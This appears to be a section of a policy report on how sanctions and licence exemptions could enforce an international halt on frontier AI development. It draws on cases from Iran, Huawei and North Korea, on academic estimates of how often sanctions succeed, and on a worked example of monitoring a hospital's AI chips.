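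## Licences and exemptions for permitted AI tools

A halt agreement would leave most AI legal. Most software that reads X-rays or predicts the shapes of proteins stays far below the limits in the MIRI draft. But a non-member's hospitals and universities buy the same processors as its frontier AI project and often pay through the same banks, so sanctions on the project could easily cut them off too. Members would therefore need to exempt permitted tools. Earlier sanctions programmes had many exemptions, but banks and suppliers often refused to use them.

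### Four kinds of exemption

Besides general licences and case-by-case specific licences, governments can issue wind-down licences, which give companies a fixed period to end their business with a newly sanctioned firm. For example, OFAC's *General License GG* (2026) allowed 30 days to end dealings with the firm Karnakis and Karnakis, and required any money owed to a blocked person to go into a frozen account.

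A standing exception is part of the law or UN resolution that authorises the sanctions. For instance, a US law passed in 2000 generally prevents the president from imposing new unilateral bans on food and medicine without Congress's approval.

Standing exceptions are harder to withdraw than licences. On 24 August 2026 the Treasury suspended several Iranian general licences, including those for academic exchanges and conferences. It also suspended the one for family remittances, which Steptoe's *Treasury Launches New Broad Iran Sanctions Initiative and Expands Secondary Sanctions Risk* (2026) dates to October 2012. Users had until 8 September to finish activities under these licences. On that day the Treasury suspended more permissions, including those for aircraft safety and emergency repairs (OFAC's *Suspension of Certain Iranian Transactions and Sanctions Regulations General Licenses* (2026)).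 Two days later it adopted a presumption of denial for specific licences on Iran, with exceptions for cases such as a risk to life (OFAC's *Iran-related and Counter Terrorism Designations* (2026)).

OFAC (2026) justified the August suspensions by citing the Iranian government's conduct, including its weapons programmes and its attempts to make money from the Strait of Hormuz. Students and families lost their exemptions because of decisions they had no part in. A hospital that relied on an AI licence would also risk losing it because of its government's conduct.

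### Internet tools in Iran

In May 2013 the Treasury issued General License D, which let Americans supply Iranians with software, services and devices for personal communication, including paid versions. General License D-1 replaced it in February 2014. Both came with a list of approved items, and OFAC confirmed that exporters did not have to decide whether a listed item was "incident to communications".

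A list of permitted tools goes out of date. D-1 went more than eight years without an update, according to Gibson Dunn (2022), and meanwhile many ordinary apps came to depend on cloud services that it did not clearly cover. Companies unsure what it covered tended to withdraw. In December 2018 the messaging company Slack closed the accounts of some people who had only visited Iran, and later apologised.

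GitHub, a Microsoft-owned site where programmers store and share code, blocked Iranian users in July 2019 (The Next Web's *GitHub is back in action in Iran again after months* (2021)). It then applied for a specific licence, and its chief executive said it had spent two years making its case to officials (Telangana Today's *GitHub to operate in Iran after green signal from US* (2021)). It received the licence in January 2021, covering all its free and paid services. The Center for Human Rights in Iran welcomed the licence but took it as evidence of General License D-1's shortcomings (*U.S. Government, Companies Can Do More to Promote Internet Freedom in Iran* (2021)). Few small companies could have spent two years seeking permission to serve customers who brought in so little money.

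The Treasury replaced General License D-1 with D-2 in September 2022, a week after protests began over the death of Mahsa Amini in police custody. The new licence added social media, video conferencing, collaboration platforms and the cloud services that support them, according to the U.S. Treasury. It also dropped the condition that communications be "personal", so providers no longer had to determine whether a conversation was private or for business. Willkie (2022) explained that developers could still apply case by case for tools outside the licence.

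Even a broad licence can leave practical obstacles. GitHub's licence for cloud services lets Iranian programmers keep their code on its site, but GitHub warns that the outside companies that process its payments may block those from Iran. It also treats Copilot, its AI programming assistant, as separate from these cloud services and says it cannot supply Copilot to Iran without further authorisation. Members of a halt agreement would have to keep updating any list of permitted AI tools to avoid similar gaps.

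In May 2024 the Treasury moved D-2 into its permanent regulations and added a limit on the computing power of the laptops and tablets that Americans could send to Iran (OFAC 2024). This is a small precedent for an exemption that depends on both a device's purpose and its computing power.

### Humanitarian aid under Resolution 2664

On 9 December 2022 the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 2664 by 14 votes, with India abstaining. The resolution exempts humanitarian aid, and other activities that support basic human needs, from every UN asset freeze. An aid agency can pay a port fee to an official whose assets are frozen without first asking a sanctions committee. The agency must make reasonable efforts to limit any benefit to people under sanctions.

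The exemption covers UN agencies, the Red Cross, and charities that receive government or UN funding and take part in UN relief plans, along with their local partners. It would probably cover an aid agency that gave a hospital a diagnostic tool, but not a hospital that bought the tool from a commercial supplier. The United States issued matching general licences for many of its sanctions programmes within two weeks, and the EU followed more gradually.

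The resolution's exemption at first lasted only two years for the sanctions on Al-Qaida and Islamic State, which made long contracts risky until Resolution 2761 removed the end date in December 2024. The exemption covers only asset freezes, not trade bans. The UN bans North Korea from importing machinery, so aid groups still need a committee's approval to bring in many kinds of medical equipment. A halt coalition could make the same mistake by exempting hospitals from its financial sanctions but not from its export controls on chips.

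In *Banning the Worst Excesses of Economic Coercion* (2026), sanctions specialists Millar and Tilahun call both resolutions progress but say humanitarian exemptions are often cumbersome and insufficient. They add that licensing is slow and can be vulnerable to political bargaining.

### Temporary licences for Huawei and MiraclePlus

When the Commerce Department listed Huawei in May 2019, it also issued a 90-day temporary general licence. The licence allowed American companies to keep existing Huawei networks running, send software updates to existing phones and share information about security flaws. The main users were rural American phone companies, which had bought Huawei's equipment because it was cheap, and Google, which supplied the phones' operating system.

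The department extended the licence five times, by 45 or 90 days each time. The first extension came on the same day as restrictions on 46 more Huawei companies (PubKGroup's *Cybersecurity, Privacy, & AI*). A phone company could never count on the licence for more than about three months, although replacing a network takes years. The department let the licence expire in August 2020 and kept only a narrow permission for security research. Congress later gave small operators $1.9 billion to remove Chinese equipment.

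The licence also left people unsure what they could still say to Huawei's engineers. In May 2019 the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, which publishes many technical journals, barred Huawei's employees from reviewing papers, then let them back within days after American officials clarified the rules. Some American companies stopped sharing technical information in groups that set standards for mobile networks, and the Commerce Department did not settle the matter until June 2020. Members of a halt agreement would need to tell researchers much sooner whether they could discuss permitted AI work with colleagues at a sanctioned laboratory.

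The October 2026 sanctions on MiraclePlus and Zhisuan came with two licences. General License 1, as its title indicates, carries over the permissions in the Treasury's existing rules on cyber sanctions, which cover some legal services and emergency medical care. Reusing this list is sensible because banks already know it and are less likely to misread it than a new one. General License 2 gives companies until 19 January 2027 to wind down business with MiraclePlus, its three related entities and certain companies they mostly own, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Over Google Trade-Secret Theft* (2026).

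General License 2 does not cover Zhisuan, so anyone doing business with it had to stop at once. The Treasury presumably thought another three months of trade with the firm at the centre of the theft was more dangerous than with its investor. A coalition could likewise give a developer's landlord and accountants time to leave but stop chip deliveries immediately. Neither licence, however, lets MiraclePlus continue its lawful work with American partners after January.

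### Lawful payments that banks refused

The best evidence on refused payments comes from charities. In a 2017 survey for the Charity & Security Network, two-thirds of US charities working abroad reported trouble with their banks. Delayed transfers were the most common problem, affecting 37 per cent. About 42 per cent had at some point carried cash instead. Fraud checks and poor local banking can also delay payments, so sanctions do not explain all of these problems. But most of these charities were doing work that American law allowed.

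The same problem has affected trade in medicine. American law exempted medicine from the sanctions on Iran, yet US exports of medicine there fell by about half in 2012. Total American exports to Iran rose in the first eight months of that year because grain companies sold more wheat. Grain traders sell large cargoes and can afford lawyers for each one, while a bank may earn very little from handling the payment for a shipment of a specialised drug.

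Iran's government was also partly responsible for the shortages. Its health minister complained in 2012 that she had received only about a quarter of the $2.4 billion set aside for importing medicine, and lost her job soon afterwards. The trade figures therefore overstate the effect of overcompliance. Cases in which a supplier gave its reasons are clearer evidence. In 2019 Human Rights Watch reported that a Swedish company had cited American sanctions when it stopped supplying Iranians with dressings for a painful skin disease, although the dressings were exempt.

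Governments have tried to reassure banks with comfort letters, in which a regulator states that it does not intend to penalise a particular kind of transaction. The earlier comparison between a bank's profit and the risk to its dollar access gives an estimate of their effect. Suppose a hospital pays $6.25 million for 200 chips, roughly the price of 200 H100s, and its bank earns a fee of 0.2 per cent, or $12,500. A large bank with dollar access worth $2 billion should refuse if it sees more than one chance in 160,000 of losing that access. A letter is unlikely to make a bank that confident, particularly since a later government could take a different view. For a small bank with dollar access worth $10 million, the threshold is one in 800, and a letter might bring the perceived risk below that.

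This is an argument for a dedicated channel through one small bank. In 2020, Switzerland opened such a channel for food and medicine to Iran, with American assurances for the Geneva bank involved. The first shipment contained cancer and transplant drugs worth about €2.3 million. Few shipments followed, mainly because Iran had little money it could freely move to Switzerland. The European channel INSTEX, described earlier, did even less business.

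When banks will not cooperate, the remaining option is cash. UN agencies in North Korea lost their banking channel in 2017 and had to bring in money by hand. After the Taliban took power in Afghanistan, the UN flew in about $1.8 billion in banknotes between December 2021 and January 2023. The flights sustained more aid than any comfort letter had, but American auditors warned that the Taliban were benefiting from the money.

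### A hospital that wants 200 chips

Suppose a hospital in a non-member state wants a diagnostic model and 200 H100 chips to run it. A member's licensing office should first ask why it needs so many. Assume that the model has 100 billion parameters and reads 20,000 tokens of scans and notes for each patient. At two operations per parameter per token, each case takes

2 × 10¹¹ × 2 × 10⁴ = 4 × 10¹⁵ operations

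Chips answering one request at a time are much less efficient than chips used for training. At 5 per cent of full speed, an H100 would take about 81 seconds per case and could handle roughly 350 cases in an eight-hour day. A hospital with 2,000 cases a day would need six chips, which it could buy within the MIRI draft's allowance of 16 H100s outside a monitored facility.

The request makes sense only if the hospital plans to do more, such as reading scans for 34 other hospitals of the same size. Even then, the chips would be idle for 16 hours a day, and they could be used for training in those hours without patients noticing. At 40 per cent of full speed, 200 H100s perform about 6.8 × 10²¹ training operations in 24 hours. Training only in the idle hours, they would pass the draft's limit of 10²³ FLOP for further training of an existing model after 22 days, and its limit of 10²⁴ FLOP for a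 new model after about seven months.

The table applies four kinds of exemption to the hospital's request.

| Exemption defined by | Would the hospital get its system? | How someone could misuse it | Checks needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use | Yes, after declaring a medical purpose | Training at night | Visits, job records and electricity readings |
| Model | The model, but the chips need separate permission | Running other software on the chips | A fingerprint of each approved file |
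| Amount of computing | Only up to the cap | Pooling chips from several buyers | A register of chips and limits on linking them |
| Supervised facility | Yes, over a network or at a monitored site | Disguising a forbidden job as a medical one | Inspectors who can examine and stop jobs |

An exemption based on use is the easiest kind to write and to explain to the public. It suits software that does only one thing, but the same chips can run medical tools or train AI models. Inspectors could instead look for signs of training, such as steady power use. The power used for medical work rises and falls with the number of patients, while 200 H100s in training draw a steady 140 kilowatts or so around the clock. A determined operator could hide this for a while by training at low power, but that would slow the run.

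An exemption by model would work like the approved list in General License D-1. Members could publish a fingerprint for each permitted model, which is a short code calculated from the model's file. Any change to the file would change the code. However, hospitals often need to adapt a model to their own patients and scanners, and each adaptation would produce a new fingerprint. If officials took months to approve each one, doctors would be left with outdated versions. Members could avoid most of this delay by automatically approving small adaptations. Training the hospital's model on a billion tokens of local records takes about 6 × 10²⁰ operations, or two hours on its 200 chips. That is less than a thousandth of the draft's limit for a new model, so members could easily tell the two apart from a record of total operations.

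A cap on computing is the simplest to enforce at the point of sale, because a supplier only has to count chips. The main danger is that many small purchases add up. Fifty hospitals with 200 chips each would have 10,000 chips, which could perform 10²⁴ operations in three days. Members could reduce this risk by selling chips in small groups without the fast connections that large training runs normally use. A diagnostic model can usually run on one such group. This protection would weaken as developers found ways to train across slower connections.

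A supervised facility gives the strongest protection against forbidden training. A hospital using one would send its scans to a data centre in a member state, or to a domestic site open to inspectors, and receive the results. It would not need its own chips if it used the foreign data centre, and the operator could stop a suspicious job within minutes. But the hospital would have to send patients' records to a foreign institution, and it would lose its diagnostic service if members withdrew access in a dispute. Inspectors at a domestic site would need the consent of a government that had refused to join the halt.

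### Loopholes and dead letters

Tight conditions on an exemption protect against forbidden training but make it more likely that nobody will use the exemption. If a hospital in a non-member country couldn't get permitted AI tools, the result would be slower diagnoses and perhaps avoidable deaths. The country's government could blame the coalition for this harm, as Iran's government has blamed sanctions for its shortages of medicine, and voters in member countries might stop supporting the sanctions. Conditions that are too loose could help a developer build the kind of system that the halt exists to prevent. Members that take the danger of superintelligence seriously would probably rather refuse some legitimate hospitals than take that risk.

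Members would not have to be equally strict with every request. Sixteen H100s are too slow to be much of a threat, so members could allow purchases of that size under a general licence that requires little more than a register of buyers. This would cover most individual hospitals. Larger users could share a supervised facility. This would also make payments easier to arrange, because hundreds of hospitals could pay one operator through one approved bank instead of each asking its own bank to handle an unusual chip purchase.

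A licence could require regular reports. A recent American licence for Venezuelan oil, described by Davis Polk (2026), requires certain sellers to report ten days after the first transaction and every 90 days while sales continue. A similar AI licence could require a hospital with 200 chips to report its total operations every 90 days. The hospital could still cheat, but in one 90-day period its chips could perform at most about 6 × 10²³ operations at training efficiency, too few to train a model above the limit from scratch.

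### Exemptions as a reward

Exemptions can also reward a government for complying in part. If a non-member first registered its large data centres, members could allow its universities to rent more computing for approved research. If it then admitted inspectors, members could license a larger supervised cluster on its territory. Closing its frontier AI project would end the sanctions altogether.

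Syria is a recent example of sanctions relief in stages. In May 2025, five months after rebels overthrew Bashar al-Assad, the US Treasury issued General License 25, which allowed dealings with the new government while many legal restrictions remained. The United States later removed the terrorist designation of HTS, the group that had led the rebels. The Treasury then revoked the licence, which most Americans no longer needed. Steptoe's *Weekly Sanctions Update* (2026) reported the revocation in August 2026.

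Iran's experience was much less encouraging. The Treasury issued an oil licence in June 2026 to support negotiations (Kurdistan24's *US Temporarily Eases Iran Oil Sanctions to Support Ongoing Nuclear, Regional Talks* (2026)), but withdrew it after about two weeks. A government that was offered extra computing on such terms would have little reason to make lasting concessions, since it could lose the computing before its researchers finished a single project.

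Using exemptions as rewards also means withdrawing them as punishment, which could unfairly penalise hospitals for their governments' conduct. Members could avoid this by writing a basic medical allowance into the halt agreement as a standing exception that no single government could suspend, and bargaining only over computing beyond it. They would still need a way to cut off a hospital caught training a forbidden model, but that decision should depend on what the hospital had done, not on the state of talks with its government.

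## What the cases and the statistics show together

Relief and exemptions can only reward a government that is willing to change course on some terms. Published estimates of how often sanctions produce such a change range from about 5 per cent to more than half. The estimates differ mostly because researchers count different cases and define success differently. Most also leave out threats that worked before any sanctions began.

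### The cases side by side

The table compares six cases. Its last row covers only banks and suppliers, because a single case cannot show which other governments decided against starting a programme. The 2026 American measures against Chinese AI developers are too recent to include.

| | Iran to 2015 | Iran from 2018 | Russia from 2022 | North Korea from 2016 | Huawei from 2019 | ZTE in 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
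| Demand | Limit enrichment | End enrichment, curb missiles and armed groups | End the war | Give up nuclear weapons | No published terms | Pay, replace the board, accept monitors |
| Coalition | UN, US, EU, some help from Asian oil buyers | US alone until 2025 | US, EU, Japan and others | UN, with fading Chinese and Russian support | US, with foreign chipmakers complying | US alone |
| Need for foreign inputs | Low | Low | High, but many sellers | Low by 2016 | High, very few sellers | High |
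| Outside helpers | Few | China | Mainly China | China, later Russia | The Chinese state | None able to replace the chips |
| Credible relief | Partly | No | No firm offer before late 2025 | No | None offered | Yes |
| Coercion | Partial success | Failure | Failure | Failure | Failure | Success |
| Denial | Weak | Weak | Partial | Strong on income, weak on weapons | Strong for some years | Strong for some weeks |
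| Deterrence of banks and suppliers | Strong | Strong in Europe, weak in China | Strong at large banks for a time | Strong at most banks | Strong at TSMC | Strong |

Sanctions caused severe economic damage in both the successes and the failures. Iran's output fell by 7 or 8 per cent in its worst year both before and after 2018, but Iran agreed to a deal only in the earlier period. North Korea lost more than 90 per cent of its recorded exports but kept its weapons. The coalition behind the sanctions, the demands on Iran and the credibility of promised relief all changed in 2018, so we cannot tell from Iran's case which change mattered most.

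ZTE and Huawei make a cleaner comparison, since the same American department acted against two Chinese makers of similar equipment about a year apart. Only ZTE received terms it could meet, but its greater reliance on American chips may explain part of the difference in outcome.

Whether restrictions kept technology from a target depended mostly on what the target could make for itself. Iran built its own centrifuges, while Huawei had no factory that could replace TSMC.

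A broad coalition was neither necessary nor sufficient for coercion to succeed. The United States succeeded alone against ZTE. China and Russia voted for the toughest resolutions on North Korea, but Kim's government refused to give up weapons it considered essential to its survival.

Six cases are too few to separate these influences. All six are also famous, and sanctions that settle a dispute in a month seldom attract as much attention, so the sample may underrepresent quick successes.

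### A success rate of one third

*Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues, 2007), from the Peterson Institute, an economics think tank in Washington, is the best-known count of sanctions cases. It covers 174 cases that began between 1914 and 2000. The team counted a case more than once if it had separate goals or phases, which gave them 204 observations.

They gave each observation two scores from 1 to 4. One is for the result: 1 means that the sanctioning state failed, 3 that it partly achieved its goal, and 4 that it achieved all or most of it. The other is for the contribution of the sanctions: 1 means that they made things worse, 2 that they did little or nothing, 3 that they helped substantially, and 4 that they were decisive. The team counts a success when

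*result* × *contribution* ≥ 9

A score of 2 on either scale limits the product to 8, so a success needs at least a 3 on both. The end of apartheid in South Africa scores 4 for the result and 3 for the sanctions' contribution, for a product of 12. The removal of Haiti's military ruler in 1994 also scores 4 for the result but only 1 for the contribution, because the sanctions drove migrants towards the United States. Its product is 4, so it counts as a failure of sanctions even though the United States got what it wanted.

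On this test, 70 of the 204 observations are successes, or 34 per cent. The test is lenient, counting goals that were only partly met and sanctions that merely helped. It is stricter about motives, since satisfying voters at home does not count as success, as Hufbauer later noted in the online magazine Cato Unbound. The scores also depend on judgement, though the team relied on earlier scholars' verdicts where possible.

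Sanctions with modest demands, such as the release of a political prisoner, succeeded 51 per cent of the time. A demand to close a frontier AI project would be closer to attempts to weaken a state's military potential or force other major policy changes, which together succeeded in 19 of 62 cases, about 30 per cent. That rate may overstate what sanctions can achieve alone, because the 62 cases include both world wars, and Hufbauer and colleagues say that sanctions seldom achieve such goals without force or the threat of it.

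Sanctions succeeded in 46 per cent of cases where the sanctioning state and its target had been on cordial terms and 19 per cent where they had been antagonists. Most of the successes against antagonists also involved force or a threat of force. Successful sanctions cost the target 3.3 per cent of national income on average, against 1.6 per cent for failed ones. They also lasted about half as long as failed ones, although the shorter duration may be as much a result of success as a cause of it.

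Financial sanctions used alone succeeded 36 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for trade controls alone. That difference is weak evidence of how well asset freezes or the loss of correspondent accounts work, because most of the financial cases were cuts in aid.

The evidence on coalitions is mixed. Connolly (2023), in *Between War and Words*, calls broad and unified coalitions the biggest determinant of success. Hufbauer and colleagues found the same average level of international cooperation in successes and failures. But when the demand was major, cooperation was higher in the successes, and this is the comparison most relevant to a halt.

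### Why Pape accepted only five successes

In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997), the political scientist Robert Pape reviewed the team's previous edition, which listed 40 successes among 115 cases. He counted a case as a success only if the target conceded a significant part of the demand, the threat or the sanctions came before the concession, and no other explanation for the concession was more credible. He sorted the 40 successes as follows.

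| Pape's verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Force decided the outcome | 18 | Guerrilla war ended white rule in Rhodesia |
| The target made no meaningful concession | 8 | Taiwan kept reprocessing nuclear fuel after promising to stop |
| The dispute was commercial | 6 | The United States sought compensation for property that Peru had seized |
| The evidence is unclear | 3 | South Africa squeezed Lesotho's economy and raided its territory at the same time |
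| Sanctions succeeded | 5 | South Korea cancelled a plant for reprocessing nuclear fuel |

Pape's treatment of military force changes the number of successes more than any other difference between his count and that of Hufbauer and colleagues. They can credit sanctions that contributed to an outcome alongside force, while Pape asks whether sanctions could have achieved it alone and gives them no credit if the target held out until it faced defeat.

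Pape's five successes are a little over 4 per cent of the 115 cases. He also removed 30 entries that he considered trade disputes, embargoes, wartime measures or double counting, which left 85 cases and raised the rate to 6 per cent. Counting the three unclear cases as successes makes it 9 per cent.

Kimberly Ann Elliott, a member of the original team, disputed Pape's recoding, and he replied in *Why Economic Sanctions Still Do Not Work*. The political scientist David Baldwin thought that people on different sides of the sanctions debate were often talking about different things. He would count harming a target for its defiance as a partial success in itself. Pape objected that, by this standard, sanctions could never fail.

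Pape's lower figure is more relevant to a coalition that has ruled out force. The MIRI draft keeps force in reserve, so the higher figure fits it somewhat better, but the outcome could not then be attributed to sanctions alone.

### Newer data

Researchers have since built much larger collections of sanctions cases. The Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions data (TIES) cover 1,412 cases between 1945 and 2005, including threats that no government carried out and disputes over trade as well as security. TIES records separately whether the target gave in fully, gave in partly or negotiated a settlement, so the success rate depends on whether a researcher counts settlements. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran was a settlement, and for many purposes a good one, but for a halt agreement, a settlement that let a non-member keep a small frontier AI project would count as a failure.

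The main finding from TIES for a halt coalition is that threats of severe costs were far more effective than threats of milder ones, according to an analysis by Bapat and colleagues cited in *Using the Carrot as the Stick*.

The Global Sanctions Data Base covers sanctions that governments actually imposed. Its first edition listed 729 between 1950 and 2016, and later editions have added many more. Its compilers judge success mainly from official statements and press reports, which probably overstates it, since governments that impose sanctions tend to say that they worked. On this measure, the success rate rose until the mid-1990s and then fell. Economists have mostly used the database to study how sanctions affect trade, which shows how much they cost but not whether the targeted government changed its policy.

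*Five Key Conditions Associated with Successful Sanctions Outcomes* (2019), from the Washington think tank CNAS, reports an academic consensus that conventional trade and financial sanctions succeed about 40 per cent of the time. It gives a rate of about 20 per cent for most targeted measures, such as bans on luxury goods. Success here means some meaningful change in behaviour, a much lower standard than closing a national programme. The review article *When Do Imposed Economic Sanctions Work* criticises the field for judging effectiveness from the sanctioning state's viewpoint.

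### Threats that leave no sanctions to count

A government that expects to give in eventually is better off doing so before sanctions start, because it avoids the economic damage. The sanctioning state also prefers this, since it keeps its trade. Sanctions therefore fall mainly on governments that would rather endure them than comply, or that doubted the threat. Drezner (2003) argues in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* that anyone who counts only imposed sanctions is studying the most stubborn targets and missing most of the successes.

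Threats that succeed before sanctions are imposed are hard to find in disputes over security, because the threatened government does not want to publicize that it gave way and the other side may not want to embarrass an ally. Only five cases in the 1990 edition of the Hufbauer data ended at the threat stage, including the dispute over South Korea's reprocessing plant. Hufbauer's team scored four of the five as complete successes.

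Drezner therefore turned to disputes in which American law requires officials to announce their threats. He gathered 195 cases in which the United States wanted other countries to lower trade barriers, respect labour standards or protect the environment. He counted a concession as significant only if the country carried out its promises.

| Subject | Successes when the case ended at the threat | Successes once the United States imposed sanctions |
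|---|---|---|
| Trade barriers | 40 of 71 (56%) | 5 of 15 (33%) |
| Labour standards | 15 of 26 (58%) | 0 of 7 |
| Environmental rules | 35 of 38 (92%) | 20 of 38 (53%) |
| All | 90 of 135 (67%) | 25 of 60 (42%) |

The threats and sanctions together succeeded in 115 of the 195 cases, or 59 per cent. A researcher who looked only at imposed sanctions would have reported a success rate of 42 per cent and missed 90 of the 115 successes.

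The difference in the trade cases narrowly misses the usual standards of statistical significance. Governments also care less about a rule on fishing nets than about a weapon, and Pape would exclude the trade disputes. Drezner replies that higher stakes would lower the overall success rate without changing the pattern, because governments that were going to concede would still do so early. That is a fair defence of his theory, but it also gives reason to expect that fewer than two-thirds of threats against frontier AI projects would work.

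He also acknowledges a possible bias in the opposite direction, because governments may avoid making threats they expect to fail, and those cases go uncounted too.

### Nuclear programmes that never started

The best evidence about threats over a strategic technology comes from *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), by the political scientist Nicholas Miller. Miller found that sanctions had not halted nuclear weapons programmes already under way, but that the threat of them had deterred states that depended on the United States from starting one. He used data on countries from 1950 to 2000, a list of American sanctions, and case studies of South Korea and Taiwan. The threat became credible in the late 1970s, when Congress passed laws requiring penalties for countries seeking nuclear weapons. Nearly a dozen countries began programmes between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple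 have since, according to Brown University's page *Nicholas Miller*.

Iran was on both sides of this divide. Miller's *Stopping the Bomb* describes how Iran scaled back its nuclear plans in the 1970s, when it was an American client facing a credible threat. After the 1979 revolution, it had no relationship with the United States left to protect, and it began seeking nuclear weapons again.

Miller's doctoral thesis, *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation*, which includes case studies of Taiwan and Pakistan, adds the exception that a credible threat can stop a programme already under way if the state depends on the United States and had underestimated the risk of sanctions. Miller uses Taiwan as evidence of success, while Pape counts it as a failure. They differ partly because of dates, since Taiwan broke its 1976 promise but gave up its programme in 1988 under further American pressure.

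Suppose that *A* states would start a project if there were no sanctions policy, that *B* states start one despite the policy, and that sanctions then stop a share *s* of those. The share of projects that the policy prevents is

1 − *B* × (1 − *s*) / *A*

If 12 states would have started projects without the policy, but only six do and sanctions stop one of those six, the success rate for imposed sanctions is 17 per cent. The policy as a whole has prevented seven of the 12 projects, or 58 per cent. But the figure of 12 is a guess, because nobody can observe what governments would have done without the policy. If only seven states would have started and six still do, the policy has prevented two of the seven projects, or 29 per cent.

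Much of the argument about Miller's work is about *A*. Saunders, Coe and colleagues (2019), in *Roundtable XI-9*, mostly found his case for sanctions convincing but raised two other explanations for the decline in new programmes. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, which restricts exports of nuclear equipment, began work in the mid-1970s, at about the same time as the American policy. The Soviet Union was also discouraging proliferation, and Coe argues that the two superpowers were in effect working together. Both explanations make it harder to credit the decline to American threats alone. They are less of a problem for the MIRI draft, which would combine threats with supply controls and the support of two superpowers.

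A threat deters only if compliance brings safety. In CNAS's *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2019), Miller argues that the United States has repeatedly failed to provide that safety. Besides Iran, he cites Iraq, which stayed under sanctions after dismantling its weapons programmes, and Libya. Libya gave up its programmes in 2003 in return for sanctions relief and informal security assurances, but eight years later a NATO air campaign helped overthrow its leader, Muammar Gaddafi.

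Repeated use can also weaken a threat. According to the research volume from William & Mary's Global Research Institute, the American threat had lost much of its force by 2022 because Russia had moved away from the dollar after 2014.

### A small state that hosts rented chips

A coalition's sanctions are most likely to work against a small state whose data centres rent chips to a foreign developer, because the state would have to give up a customer rather than a national programme. This would count as a modest demand in the Hufbauer data. Modest demands there succeeded about half the time or more when relations with the target were cordial or neutral, but only 13 per cent of the time against antagonists.

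Coercion and deterrence are both plausible here. The host government wants its banks and data centres to keep their access to foreign money and chips, and it gains little from the training run beyond rent and some tax revenue. Within a day of the listing, Malaysia advised its data centres to cut ties with the listed companies. This is only one case, and the companies were a small part of a large industry, but it fits Drezner's argument that governments that intend to comply do so early.

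The main exception would be a host with a powerful protector. In the Hufbauer data, sanctions episodes lasted more than 13 years on average when another major power helped the target, and less than six when none did. A protector that supplied its own chips and paid in its own currency would remove most of the coalition's leverage.

### A mid-sized state with its own programme

Whether sanctions can deter a country with its own engineers from pursuing a national AI project depends largely on whether the project has started. Miller's findings suggest that sanctions could plausibly deter a country before it starts, if it trades heavily with members or relies on them for its defence.

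South Korea's planned reprocessing plant is the closest precedent. South Korea was an American ally that needed a foreign supplier, and France had not yet built the plant. A state that has ordered chips but not received them would be in a similar position. Pape accepted the case only with reservations, because the reasons for South Korea's decision to cancel it are unclear.

Once the project is under way, denial is more promising than coercion, since most mid-sized countries would be even less able than Huawei was to replace a foreign chipmaker. But denial does little about chips the country already has.

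Persuading the government to close a working project would be much harder. In the Hufbauer data, demands for other major policy changes succeeded in 56 per cent of cases where relations had been cordial and in none where they had been antagonistic. The percentages are rough because the group has only 33 cases, but they suggest that a coalition could reasonably try coercion on an ally but should not count on it against an enemy.

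### A superpower

The statistics are a poor guide to sanctions on the United States or China. In the Hufbauer data, the sanctioning state's economy was typically about 105 times as large as the target's. Hufbauer's team expects sanctions to fail when the target is larger and has more economic leverage, unless the sanctioning state cares far more about the issue.

The Arab oil embargo of 1973 is one of the few precedents for a group of smaller states withholding a vital input from a superpower. Hufbauer and colleagues counted it as a success in their 1990 edition, but Pape counted it as a failure because the Arab states gave it up after the United States and the Netherlands refused to change their policies towards Israel. The embargo cost the two target countries about 0.4 per cent of their combined national income. Withholding chips or chipmaking machines would hurt an American AI developer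 more directly, but Washington would have many more ways to retaliate than it used in 1973.

Denial is plausible against China for some years. The best evidence is that Huawei's expected output of computing power in 2026 is just under 4 per cent of Nvidia's. China's support for Huawei over seven years is equally good evidence that coercion would not work.

In an earlier and much longer attempt at denial, a group of Western countries known as CoCom restricted sales of advanced technology to the Soviet Union and its allies from around 1950 until the 1990s. Hufbauer and colleagues cite it as a case where extensive cooperation did not guarantee success. Pape would not call it a failure of coercion, because it aimed to hold back Soviet military technology and set no conditions that Moscow could meet. A halt coalition facing a superpower would probably have to settle for the same limited aim.

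The threat of retaliation could also deter countries from imposing sanctions. If it could make even the United States hesitate to list Chinese companies, a coalition of middle powers would find it harder to convince either superpower that it meant to impose sanctions.

### How AI differs from the earlier targets

The earlier comparison of gains and costs showed that a government that expects a decisive advantage from superintelligence is hard to coerce. Fear of the same technology could strengthen the sanctioning coalition, because members who expected it to cause extinction would accept greater losses than sanctioning governments usually do. The prospect of a decisive advantage matters little to a small state that only rents out chips.

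Private companies lead frontier AI development in the United States and China. This favours the coalition at first, because companies need investors, banks and foreign customers. ZTE, for example, gave in within months. The advantage shrinks if the state takes over the funding, as China partly did for Huawei.

The concentration of suppliers makes denial easier, because members would need to persuade only a handful of firms. But the target would spend more on replacing those firms the longer the controls lasted.

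Copying makes denial much harder for AI than for nuclear weapons. A state that steals a centrifuge design still has years of building ahead, whereas anyone with suitable chips can run a copied model almost at once. Denial therefore has to work before a spy steals the model or its developer publishes it, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3.

Copying also changes how much success a coalition needs. Suppose that five non-members each start a frontier AI project and that members have an 80 per cent chance of stopping each one. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of stopping all five is

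0.8⁵ ≈ 33%

Stopping four nuclear programmes out of five would be a good result, because the fifth state would be very unlikely to give its weapons away. The same success rate against AI developers could achieve less, because the remaining developer could publish its model. A government hoping for a decisive advantage would have good reason to keep the model secret, but a start-up looking for users might not, and spies could steal it from either.
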